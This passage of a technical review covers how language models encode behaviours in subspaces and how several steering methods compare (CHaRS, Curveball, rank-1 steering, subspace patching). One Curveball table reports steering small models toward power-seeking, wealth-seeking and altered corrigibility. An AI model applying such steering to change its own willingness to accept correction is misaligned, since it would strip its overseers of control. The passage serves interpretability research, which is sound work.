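The method works because mixing groups spreads the points out. If 10,000 points lie along a line of length 1, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.00005. If the same number fill a square of side 1, that distance is about 0.005, a hundred times as much. A block that contains one group of exclusive features holds points on a few rays, where neighbours are close, while a block that takes one dimension from each of two groups holds all their combinations, which fill an area.

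Huang and Hahn also justify the method without relying on groups. Distances between neighbouring points reflect entropy, a measure of how spread out the points are. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them less dependent on one another. They call this justification heuristic. Standard entropy estimates use the logarithm of the distance, whereas the method uses the distance itself.

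They tested the blocks on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had worked out how the model performs two simple tasks. In one, the model has to choose a later year than the one in the prompt. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from a prompt containing a different year, and measured how much the probability of the valid answers fell. Replacing one 64-dimensional block lowered it by 29.7 percentage points, and replacing any of the other twelve lowered it by at most 5.4.

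Huang and Hahn measured this concentration across five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if a single block has all the effect. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder directions and 0.21 to 0.38 for PCA, random rotations and the original coordinates. They had picked the best of 24 settings on these same tests, but 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56, so the choice of settings doesn't explain the advantage. However, before correcting for block size, the clustered directions did better on two of the five tests.

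Huang and Hahn interpreted each block by looking for other inputs whose activations point in nearly the same direction within it. After the fifth layer, GPT-2 had separate blocks for the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Another block mostly tracked repetition, and several others tracked the current token and its immediate context. They reached no clear conclusion about two of the eleven blocks in this layer, or about four of the thirteen in a later one.

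In one of the unexplained blocks, almost all activations pointed in a similar direction and differed mainly in length. A block with the same pattern in another layer had the largest effect in one test, almost three times the next largest. Being unable to interpret a subspace is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Huang and Hahn wrote prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B that contradict what the model knows. For example, one prompt claimed that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked which prize he won. Without intervention, Qwen repeated the claim about 60% of the time. One block seemed to carry the model's own knowledge. When Huang and Hahn replaced its contents with those from a prompt about an invented person, the model always repeated the claim. Another block mattered mainly for copying from the prompt. They chose the settings for this experiment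 by trying several and keeping the best, and they note that the full mechanism in these models is unknown.

The smallest block in the GPT-2 experiments had 32 dimensions, whereas studies of refusal and deception usually find only a few directions. A block of that size could contain several behavioural modes. Huang and Hahn expect that more computation would allow finer partitions.

### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

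Huang and Hahn's blocks must be perpendicular, but the subspaces in a sum need not be. Suppose a = (1, 0) is the direction for refusal, b = (0.71, 0.71) is the direction for flattery, and the activation is 2a + b. Projecting out a removes the refusal but also half of b's squared length, because b has a component along a. A general linear map can instead convert the activation into its amounts of a and b, which are 2 and 1. Setting the first amount to zero and converting back leaves b intact.

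In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use this difference to define three levels of modularity. A network is modular at the unit level if two functions use separate neurons, at the orthogonal level if a rotation separates them, and at the linear level if an invertible linear map does. At each level, the transformed activation has one block for each function and a third block for everything else. Unlike Huang and Hahn, they train the map with labels or matched examples for the two functions.

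Saha and colleagues ran their causal tests on recurrent networks, which update the same 256 units at every time step. In one task, the network receives motion and colour signals and must report the one a cue indicates. They set a block to zero at every step and measured the accuracy for both signals, which was 87.2% without the edit. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour block lowered it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion.

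Saha and colleagues' index of double dissociation is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if that is negative. For these averages it is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 percentage points, or about 0.28. The highest value one could expect is about 0.37, because guessing scores 50% on this task, although they describe 1 as perfect.

They also trained networks on eleven other tasks and tried to separate two that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives the index for networks with two different activation functions (softplus and tanh), and for the motion and colour task.

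| Network and functions | Units | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

In the tanh networks, the two functions relied on separate subspaces rather than separate sets of neurons. A flexible map can't produce this result from just any data. For motion and colour, maps with the same amount of stretching but random orientation gave an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled labels gave 0.010. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the index never exceeded about 0.05.

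The motion and colour networks also show that a direction can predict a signal well even if removing it barely affects accuracy. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal with an R² of 0.77, and another predicted colour with an R² of 0.76, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network's decisions depended on subspaces with more dimensions, and the index levelled off at around 15 to 20 dimensions per function.

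The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. The paper's abstract mentions ablation in these models too, but the experiments measured which images or sentences were nearest neighbours in each block. In the vision model Swin-Base, 16 times as many of an image's neighbours shared its style in the style block as in the content block. The ratio was 7 for a rotation and 1.1 for a division of the neurons. Results were similar for most other vision models but weak for the ResNet family, an older kind of convolutional network.

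In the language model Pythia 410M, one block was trained to match sentences by grammatical structure and the other by meaning. The score was the structure block's accuracy at finding sentences with the same structure, minus the meaning block's accuracy at the same task, divided by the structure block's accuracy. It was 0.94 for the linear map, 0.85 for a rotation and 0.33 for a division of the neurons.

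Such results show that a linear map can make one property dominate the distances within a block. The other property may still be present, because the map can shrink the directions that carry it without removing them, so a probe might still read it. The results also don't show that the model's behaviour depends on the block. Saha and colleagues name a behavioural test as a natural next step, such as removing the content block and checking whether a vision model still recognises textures but not objects.

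### Choosing a structure

The table compares the basic structures, which researchers can also combine, as Huang and Hahn do with their groups.

| Structure | What it assumes | Mixing it handles | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled subspace | All modes fit within one small set of directions | Any blend, but without identifying the modes | Common or high-variance modes dominate the fit, and the subspace includes blends that never occur |
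| Union of subspaces | Each activation belongs to one mode | Different modes in different inputs | Needs up to 2ᴷ pieces if K modes combine freely, and labels are uncertain where pieces cross |
| Sum of subspaces | Modes add up without interacting | Several modes in one activation | Allows combinations that never occur, and has no unique split if the subspaces share a direction |
| Sparse dictionary | Only a few of many directions are active at once | Both kinds, up to the usual number of active directions | Scatters one mode or one curve over many latents without marking that they belong together |
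| Cone | Directions combine only with non-negative weights | Several modes in one activation, each at its own strength | Can't represent a direction's opposite without adding it separately |
| Curved manifold | Activations vary smoothly along a curve or surface | Gradual change between related states, such as days of the week | Needs data all along the curve, and doesn't suit modes that switch on and off independently |

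## Steering with one direction or with several

Most steering methods add the same vector to every activation. If a behaviour takes several forms, or a model represents it differently in different contexts, one vector may be a poor compromise. Some newer methods therefore vary the vector with the input. These methods have produced gains, but few experiments compare them with a well-tuned single vector.

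### What a single vector assumes

Suppose a researcher wants to move activations from toxic text to where activations from neutral text lie. Optimal transport looks for the map that turns one distribution into the other at the lowest average cost, where the cost of moving a point is the squared distance. If both sets follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, and their means are m₁ and m₂, the cheapest map is

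T(h) = h + (m₂ − m₁).

One way to steer with a single direction is to add the difference-in-means vector to every activation. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) use a known result to show that a single steering vector assumes the target activations are a shifted copy of the source activations.

If the covariances differ, the map that matches the target's mean and covariance with the least average movement is T(h) = m₂ + A(h − m₁), where the matrix A reshapes the spread of the source. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Then T(h) = 5 + 2h, so an activation at −1 moves by 4 and one at 1 moves by 6. Adding 5 to every activation would match the mean but leave the standard deviation at 1 instead of 2.

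The error is larger when the activations form clusters. Suppose half the toxic texts are insults, with activations centred at (0, 0), and half are threats, centred at (10, 0). The neutral counterparts of the insults are centred at (0, 4), and those of the threats at (14, 0). Insults therefore need a shift of (0, 4) and threats a shift of (4, 0). Shifting both by the difference in means, (2, 2), leaves each cluster 2.8 units from its target.

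### Matching clusters with CHaRS

The method that Abdullaev and colleagues propose, CHaRS, gives different regions of activation space different shifts:

1. Use K-means to divide the source activations into K clusters with centres aᵢ, and separately divide the target activations into K clusters with centres bⱼ.
2. Find a cheap plan for moving the source clusters onto the target clusters, where moving from aᵢ to bⱼ costs ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖². The plan is a table of numbers Pᵢⱼ, each giving the share of the data that moves from source cluster i to target cluster j.
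3. Compute the shift bⱼ − aᵢ for every pair of clusters.
4. While the model runs, average these shifts, giving more weight to clusters near the current activation h.

The resulting steering vector is

v(h) = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ)(bⱼ − aᵢ) / Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ),

where k(h, a) = exp(−‖h − a‖²/2σ²) measures closeness. The researcher can scale v(h) to make the steering stronger or weaker. Because the method matches clusters rather than individual activations, it doesn't need paired examples.

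Step 2 minimises the total cost plus an entropy term, λ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, which spreads each source cluster over several targets. In the example, each correct match has a cost of 16, while the wrong matches have costs of 196 for insults and 116 for threats. With λ = 100, the plan moves 80% of each cluster to the correct target and 20% to the other. With a much smaller λ, nearly all of each cluster goes to the correct target. With a very large λ, each source cluster is spread over all the targets in proportion to their size, so the shifts point towards the overall target mean.

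The blending in step 4 is also quite soft. Abdullaev and colleagues set σ from the median squared distance between the activation and the cluster centres. For an activation at the exact centre of the insults, the squared distances to the two centres are 0 and 100, with a median of 50. If σ² = 50 and the matching is exact, the insult shift gets 73% of the weight and the threat shift 27%. The result is (1.1, 2.9), which leaves the activation 1.5 units from its target instead of 2.8. With this choice of σ, a cluster at the median distance always keeps 61% of the weight it would have at distance zero, so the shift never comes from a single cluster alone. The average of all the shifts, weighted by P, is the ordinary difference-in-means vector, so CHaRS in effect adds a regional correction to that vector.

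The theory behind CHaRS gives every cluster its own covariance, and therefore its own directions of variation. Covariances estimated from a few activations in thousands of dimensions are noisy, so the practical version assumes that matched clusters have the same covariance, which reduces each map to a translation. Each cluster then has its own centre but no subspace of its own, so good results with CHaRS are not evidence that a behaviour occupies several subspaces.

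Abdullaev and colleagues also tried a separate diagonal covariance for each cluster and found no improvement, possibly because they had too little data. But a diagonal covariance can only stretch a cluster along the coordinate axes, which have no special meaning in the residual stream. Ghahramani and Hinton's mixture model would be a better test because it gives each cluster a low-rank subspace.

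The shifts fit in one small subspace. K centres differ from their mean along at most K − 1 directions, so the shifts between two sets of K centres vary along at most 2K − 2 directions, or eight when each set has five clusters. A variant called CHaRS-PCT keeps only the leading directions.

### Toxicity and image style

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, an earlier method that learns one affine map from source to target activations, in the two tests below. They applied both methods one layer at a time, fitting each layer after steering the ones before it. In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to elicit toxic text. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a judge model classified as toxic, the perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, and the accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

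| Model | Steering | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 10.77 | 14.40 | 53.03 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 4.60 | 14.62 | 51.77 |
| Gemma2-2B | CHaRS | 3.63 | 15.06 | 50.69 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 14.60 | 9.17 | 65.52 |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 7.73 | 9.32 | 64.64 |
| Llama3-8B | CHaRS | 4.80 | 9.85 | 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 10.27 | 10.13 | 74.26 |
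| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear-AcT | 6.10 | 10.36 | 73.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CHaRS | 4.97 | 10.61 | 73.41 |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT in all three models, most clearly in Llama3-8B. Abdullaev and colleagues write that it does not degrade general ability, but perplexity and MMLU were slightly worse than with Linear-AcT in every case. Some of the advantage could come from stronger steering, and a comparison at equal perplexity would show how much. Linear-AcT uses an affine map, which includes a single shift as a special case, so doing better than it is encouraging. But the comparison didn't include a plain difference-in-means vector, so we can't tell how much several shifts improve on one.

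Abdullaev and colleagues steered the image generator FLUX.1 towards a "sketch" or "cyberpunk" look, and 44 people chose between images made with the two methods. For the sketch style, people preferred CHaRS in 78.9% of comparisons of style and 63.1% of comparisons of how well the image matched its caption. For cyberpunk, the figures were 54.3% and 59.8%. The cyberpunk style result is 4.3 percentage points above an even split, which is not much more than the reported standard deviation of 3.4. The standard for keeping the content was also fairly loose. In one example, the horses in the caption turned into cars, which the researchers count as preserving the meaning because both are modes of transport.

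### Steering along a curve

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies the shift smoothly across activations instead of dividing them into clusters. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which amounts to appending products of coordinates, such as h₁² and h₁h₂, to each activation vector and running PCA on the enlarged vectors. The method computes the mean of each class in the resulting space, moves an activation in the direction from one mean to the other, and maps the result approximately back to the original space. It then adds back the part of the activation that the kernel components miss. A straight step in the enlarged space usually corresponds to a curved path among the original activations, so the direction and length of the shift depend on the starting point.

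They compared this with a difference-in-means vector in two small models. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matched a behaviour. The last four rows give the increase in a judge's score, out of 100, for the tone of open-ended replies. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball |
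|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |

Curveball did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, and the linear vector did better in five. The linear vector barely changed any of the four behaviours in Phi-3.5-mini, so the very large gap for corrigibility may be due more to a badly tuned baseline than to curved geometry. Raval and colleagues steered at one fixed layer in each model, which they chose because the classes were easy to separate there.

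To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues looked at the corrigibility data in the Llama model. They clustered the activations from examples that don't show the behaviour, then computed a steering vector for each cluster using the matching activations from examples that do. These vectors formed separate groups, some distance from the global vector. Raval and colleagues conclude that a linear vector has to compromise between regions that need different shifts. But corrigibility is the one behaviour in the Llama model where the linear vector did slightly better, so adapting to such regions doesn't necessarily help.

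Clusters can also appear to need different shifts even when the data have no distinct regions. Suppose the activations with and without the behaviour each form a single round cloud, and each activation is paired with one in the other cloud that lies in the same direction from its own mean but only 80% as far away. A cluster 5 units to the left of one mean then has partners 4 units to the left of the other. Its steering vector is the global one plus 1 unit to the right, while a cluster 5 units to the right gets an extra 1 unit to the left. Repeating the analysis on synthetic data from a single cloud would show how much of the grouping arises this way.

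Raval and colleagues also measured how far activation space departs from flat geometry. They trained autoencoders on the activations. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two points, measured after decoding the path into activation space, by the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's compressed space. Ratios well above 1 were common, which they take as evidence against linearity. But a linear decoder that triples every distance would give a ratio of 3 everywhere, so a high ratio alone is not evidence of curvature.

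Their most useful diagnostic may be a simpler one, the correlation between the length of Curveball's shift and the distance between paired activations. In the Llama model, this correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball did better, −0.42 for corrigibility, and close to zero for most of the tones. They suggest checking this correlation before choosing between linear and curved steering.

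### Different directions at different points in a solution

A reasoning model's activations change as it works through a problem, and a direction that helps at one step may not help at another. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) build a bank of directions for different stages. They aim to make repeated attempts at a problem more useful, because trained reasoning models tend to follow similar paths each time.

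Zhang and colleagues first had the model solve 200 mathematics problems and found the step boundaries where it was least certain of the next token. At each boundary they sampled 32 next steps, and a judge model labelled each step by whether it made progress. They then subtracted the average activation of the unproductive steps from that of each productive step, which gave a set of directions for that boundary. They clustered the boundaries by the model's activation there, which gave eight to ten regions depending on the model. Within each region they clustered the directions into four to eight groups and averaged each group.

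When the model reaches an uncertain boundary in a new problem, the method finds the region nearest to the current activation, picks one of that region's directions at random and adds it throughout the next step. Having several directions lets the method match the steering to the current state, and the random choice makes separate attempts more varied.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, steering raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in four attempts from 75.2% to 81.9%, while the best competing method reached 79.0%. For Qwen3-14B, steering raised the share from 78.6% to 84.4%, and the best competing method reached 81.3%. The average success rate of single attempts also rose, by 3.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 4.0 for Qwen3-14B, so the gain doesn't come only from more varied attempts. Some results on individual benchmarks depend on very few problems. On the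 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 83.3% with steering and 76.7% with the best competing method, a difference of two problems.

The five competing methods relied on ordinary step-by-step reasoning, varied prompts, mixed model weights, adjusted sampling temperatures or predictions from intermediate layers, and none used a steering vector. Zhang and colleagues also removed the parts of their method one at a time. Performance fell most when they stopped matching the direction to the state, with a relative drop of up to 5% in the share of problems solved within four attempts. This supports choosing a direction that suits the current state, at least once a bank of specialised directions exists. A direct test of several directions against one would apply a single, carefully tuned average direction at the same uncertain boundaries.

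### How far a single vector can go

Steering with one vector may work poorly only because researchers applied it at the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* with 20 concepts, including hedging, moralising and describing everything in terms of cooking. For each concept, they searched over layers and strengths in three models and used a judge model to score the steered replies from 0 to 100.

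In Gemma 3 27B, the best single vector for each concept scored between 74.2 and 92.9. Scores varied more in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 2B, where the lowest were 59.9 and 55.3, both for evil replies. The best layer differed between concepts, so using one layer for all of them, as Raval and colleagues did, can make a usable vector look ineffective.

Robertson and colleagues also found a way to narrow the search that takes little compute. They measured how well the activation differences for a concept aligned with one another at the last token of the prompt, and searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment. This reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2 on average, with almost no change in the final score, though it noticeably worsened results for 8 of the 60 concept-model combinations.

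Some concepts remained hard to steer even with a good search. For each concept, Robertson and colleagues used five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, giving 500 differences in activation. They define a concept's granularity as the average cosine between differences for the same question, divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. Granularity is high when the direction is consistent within a question but changes from one question to the next. Across the 60 combinations, the best score tended to be lower when granularity was higher. The correlation was −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best score.

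On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variance in the directions, the choice of prompt pair for 16%, and the interaction between the two for the rest. Robertson and colleagues treat the question's share as a limit on any single vector, but some of their results suggest that this limit is not very strict. The directions for sycophancy and humour depended heavily on the question, but single vectors still scored 84.8 and 86.6 on these behaviours in Gemma 3 27B.

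The example of insults and threats suggests a reason. Suppose the model's toxicity depends only on the sum of an activation's two coordinates, and falls as that sum rises. Insults need a shift of (0, 4) to reach their neutral counterparts and threats need (4, 0), so either shift raises the sum by 4. The single vector (2, 2) also raises it by 4, so it reduces toxicity just as much, even though neither cluster reaches its neutral counterpart. Steering only has to change whatever later layers respond to, not match the whole distribution as optimal transport tries to do. Separate shifts may still cause fewer side effects, because they leave activations closer to ones the model normally produces.

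Robertson and colleagues took the main direction along which the average differences for individual questions varied, and steered with it for eight concepts. The score was 18.8 points lower than with the ordinary vector, and the direction seemed unable to produce the concepts at all. Much of the variation between questions may therefore have little to do with the behaviour. However, adding one fixed direction doesn't test whether a separate vector for each question would help.

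They also tried clustering, but unlike CHaRS, they used it to remove misleading examples. At each layer, they averaged the differences for each of the five prompt pairs, kept the largest group of these averages with mutual cosines above 0.7, and averaged that group into a single vector.

Even this kind of clustering helped only sometimes. The largest gain was 3.19 points at the selected layer and strength, for replies containing invented facts in Gemma 2 2B. When the vectors made with and without clustering used the same settings, the clustered one scored higher 67% of the time, with an average gain of 0.76 points. For the same concept in Gemma 3 27B, clustering lowered the score by 1.34 points at matched settings. Based on a small pilot test, clustering was recommended for only 6 of the 60 combinations. Because this method discards the rejected pairs, it can't test whether they represent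 a real second mode that needs its own vector. For concepts with high granularity, Robertson and colleagues propose methods that choose between several vectors.

### A subspace that works without being used

Successful steering is evidence that a direction can change behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour in another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen with subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component in a subspace with the component from another input.

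Suppose the activation is (1, 0, 1) for refusals and (−1, 0, −1) for flattering replies, and the model refuses whenever 3x₂ + x₃ is positive. Only the third coordinate determines the behaviour, because the second is always zero and later layers don't use the first. The first still identifies the mode perfectly, and changing the second could have a strong effect.

The component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (−0.5, −0.5, 0) for the flattering reply and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the refusal. Replacing the first with the second changes the flattering activation from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The value of 3x₂ + x₃ rises from −1 to 2, and the model refuses. The component along this direction therefore predicts the mode perfectly, and patching it changes the behaviour, although the direction has no component along x₃, the coordinate the model relies on.

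The patch works by using information from x₁ to activate x₂, which is normally dormant. Patching x₁ alone has no effect, and patching x₂ alone replaces zero with zero. Patching the whole plane of x₁ and x₂ also fails, because it produces (1, 0, −1), which leaves 3x₂ + x₃ at −1. It is therefore a warning sign when patching a direction has a strong effect but patching a larger subspace that contains it has none.

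Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something. Patching one direction among a layer's neurons changed the answer considerably, while patching all of the layer's neurons had almost no effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed the part of it that doesn't affect the layer's output. They recommend checking a subspace against other evidence about how the model performs the task.

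In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. A direction can include an unused component without being misleading. In the example, the difference between the two modes is (2, 0, 2), which includes the ignored coordinate x₁ but also the coordinate that matters. A better test than looking for an unused component is to remove it and check whether the rest of the direction still has its effect.

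A dormant pathway may be good enough for steering, although it produces activations the model never normally has and could cause unexpected side effects. It is wrong as an account of how the model decides. The risk of finding such a pathway also depends on how a researcher looks for the direction. A difference-in-means vector has no component along x₂, because x₂ is zero in both modes. A search that optimises the model's output, like the one Wollschläger and colleagues used for refusal, can find a component along x₂ because it improves the result.

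### Predicting disagreement without causing it

In the opposite failure, a subspace predicts a behaviour but has little effect on it. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, found such subspaces in three models that accept text, images and audio. They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions in audio and image versions, and studied why the two answers sometimes differed.

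Cho and Park trained a linear probe on activations at the position where the model is about to answer, to predict which of four options it would choose. The probe has four weight vectors, but only three independent directions matter, because adding the same amount to every option's score doesn't change the prediction. They call the space spanned by these directions the answer subspace. They projected it out of the activations for both versions and trained a second probe on what remained to predict whether the answers would differ. Two directions captured most of what this second probe used.

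The remainder predicted disagreement better than the answer subspace in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.042 to 0.225 in balanced accuracy. This comparison favours the remainder because it has thousands of dimensions and the answer subspace has only three. But further tests suggest that the two directions carry a real signal. They were nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates audio from images, and disagreement remained predictable among questions with the same answer in the audio version.

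Cho and Park then shifted activations by equal amounts in each subspace. Shifts in the answer subspace often changed the model's choice, while shifts along the two disagreement directions had about as little effect as random ones. Shifting activations in the answer subspace for only one version of a question caused disagreement on questions the model had previously answered consistently. Applying the same shift to both versions mostly preserved agreement.

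The two directions might track something that accompanies disagreement, such as the difficulty of the question. Models would give inconsistent answers more often when questions are hard, so a difficulty signal would predict disagreement even if changing the signal didn't change any answers. Such a signal could also pass both of Cho and Park's controls.

The intervention on the answer subspace can create disagreement, but it doesn't establish how disagreement normally arises, because changing only one of two matching answers will always make them differ. The cause could lie much earlier, for instance in how the model processes the sound or the image. To look for it, a researcher could take questions whose two versions get different answers, copy activations from one version into the other at successive layers and positions, and see where the answers begin to match.
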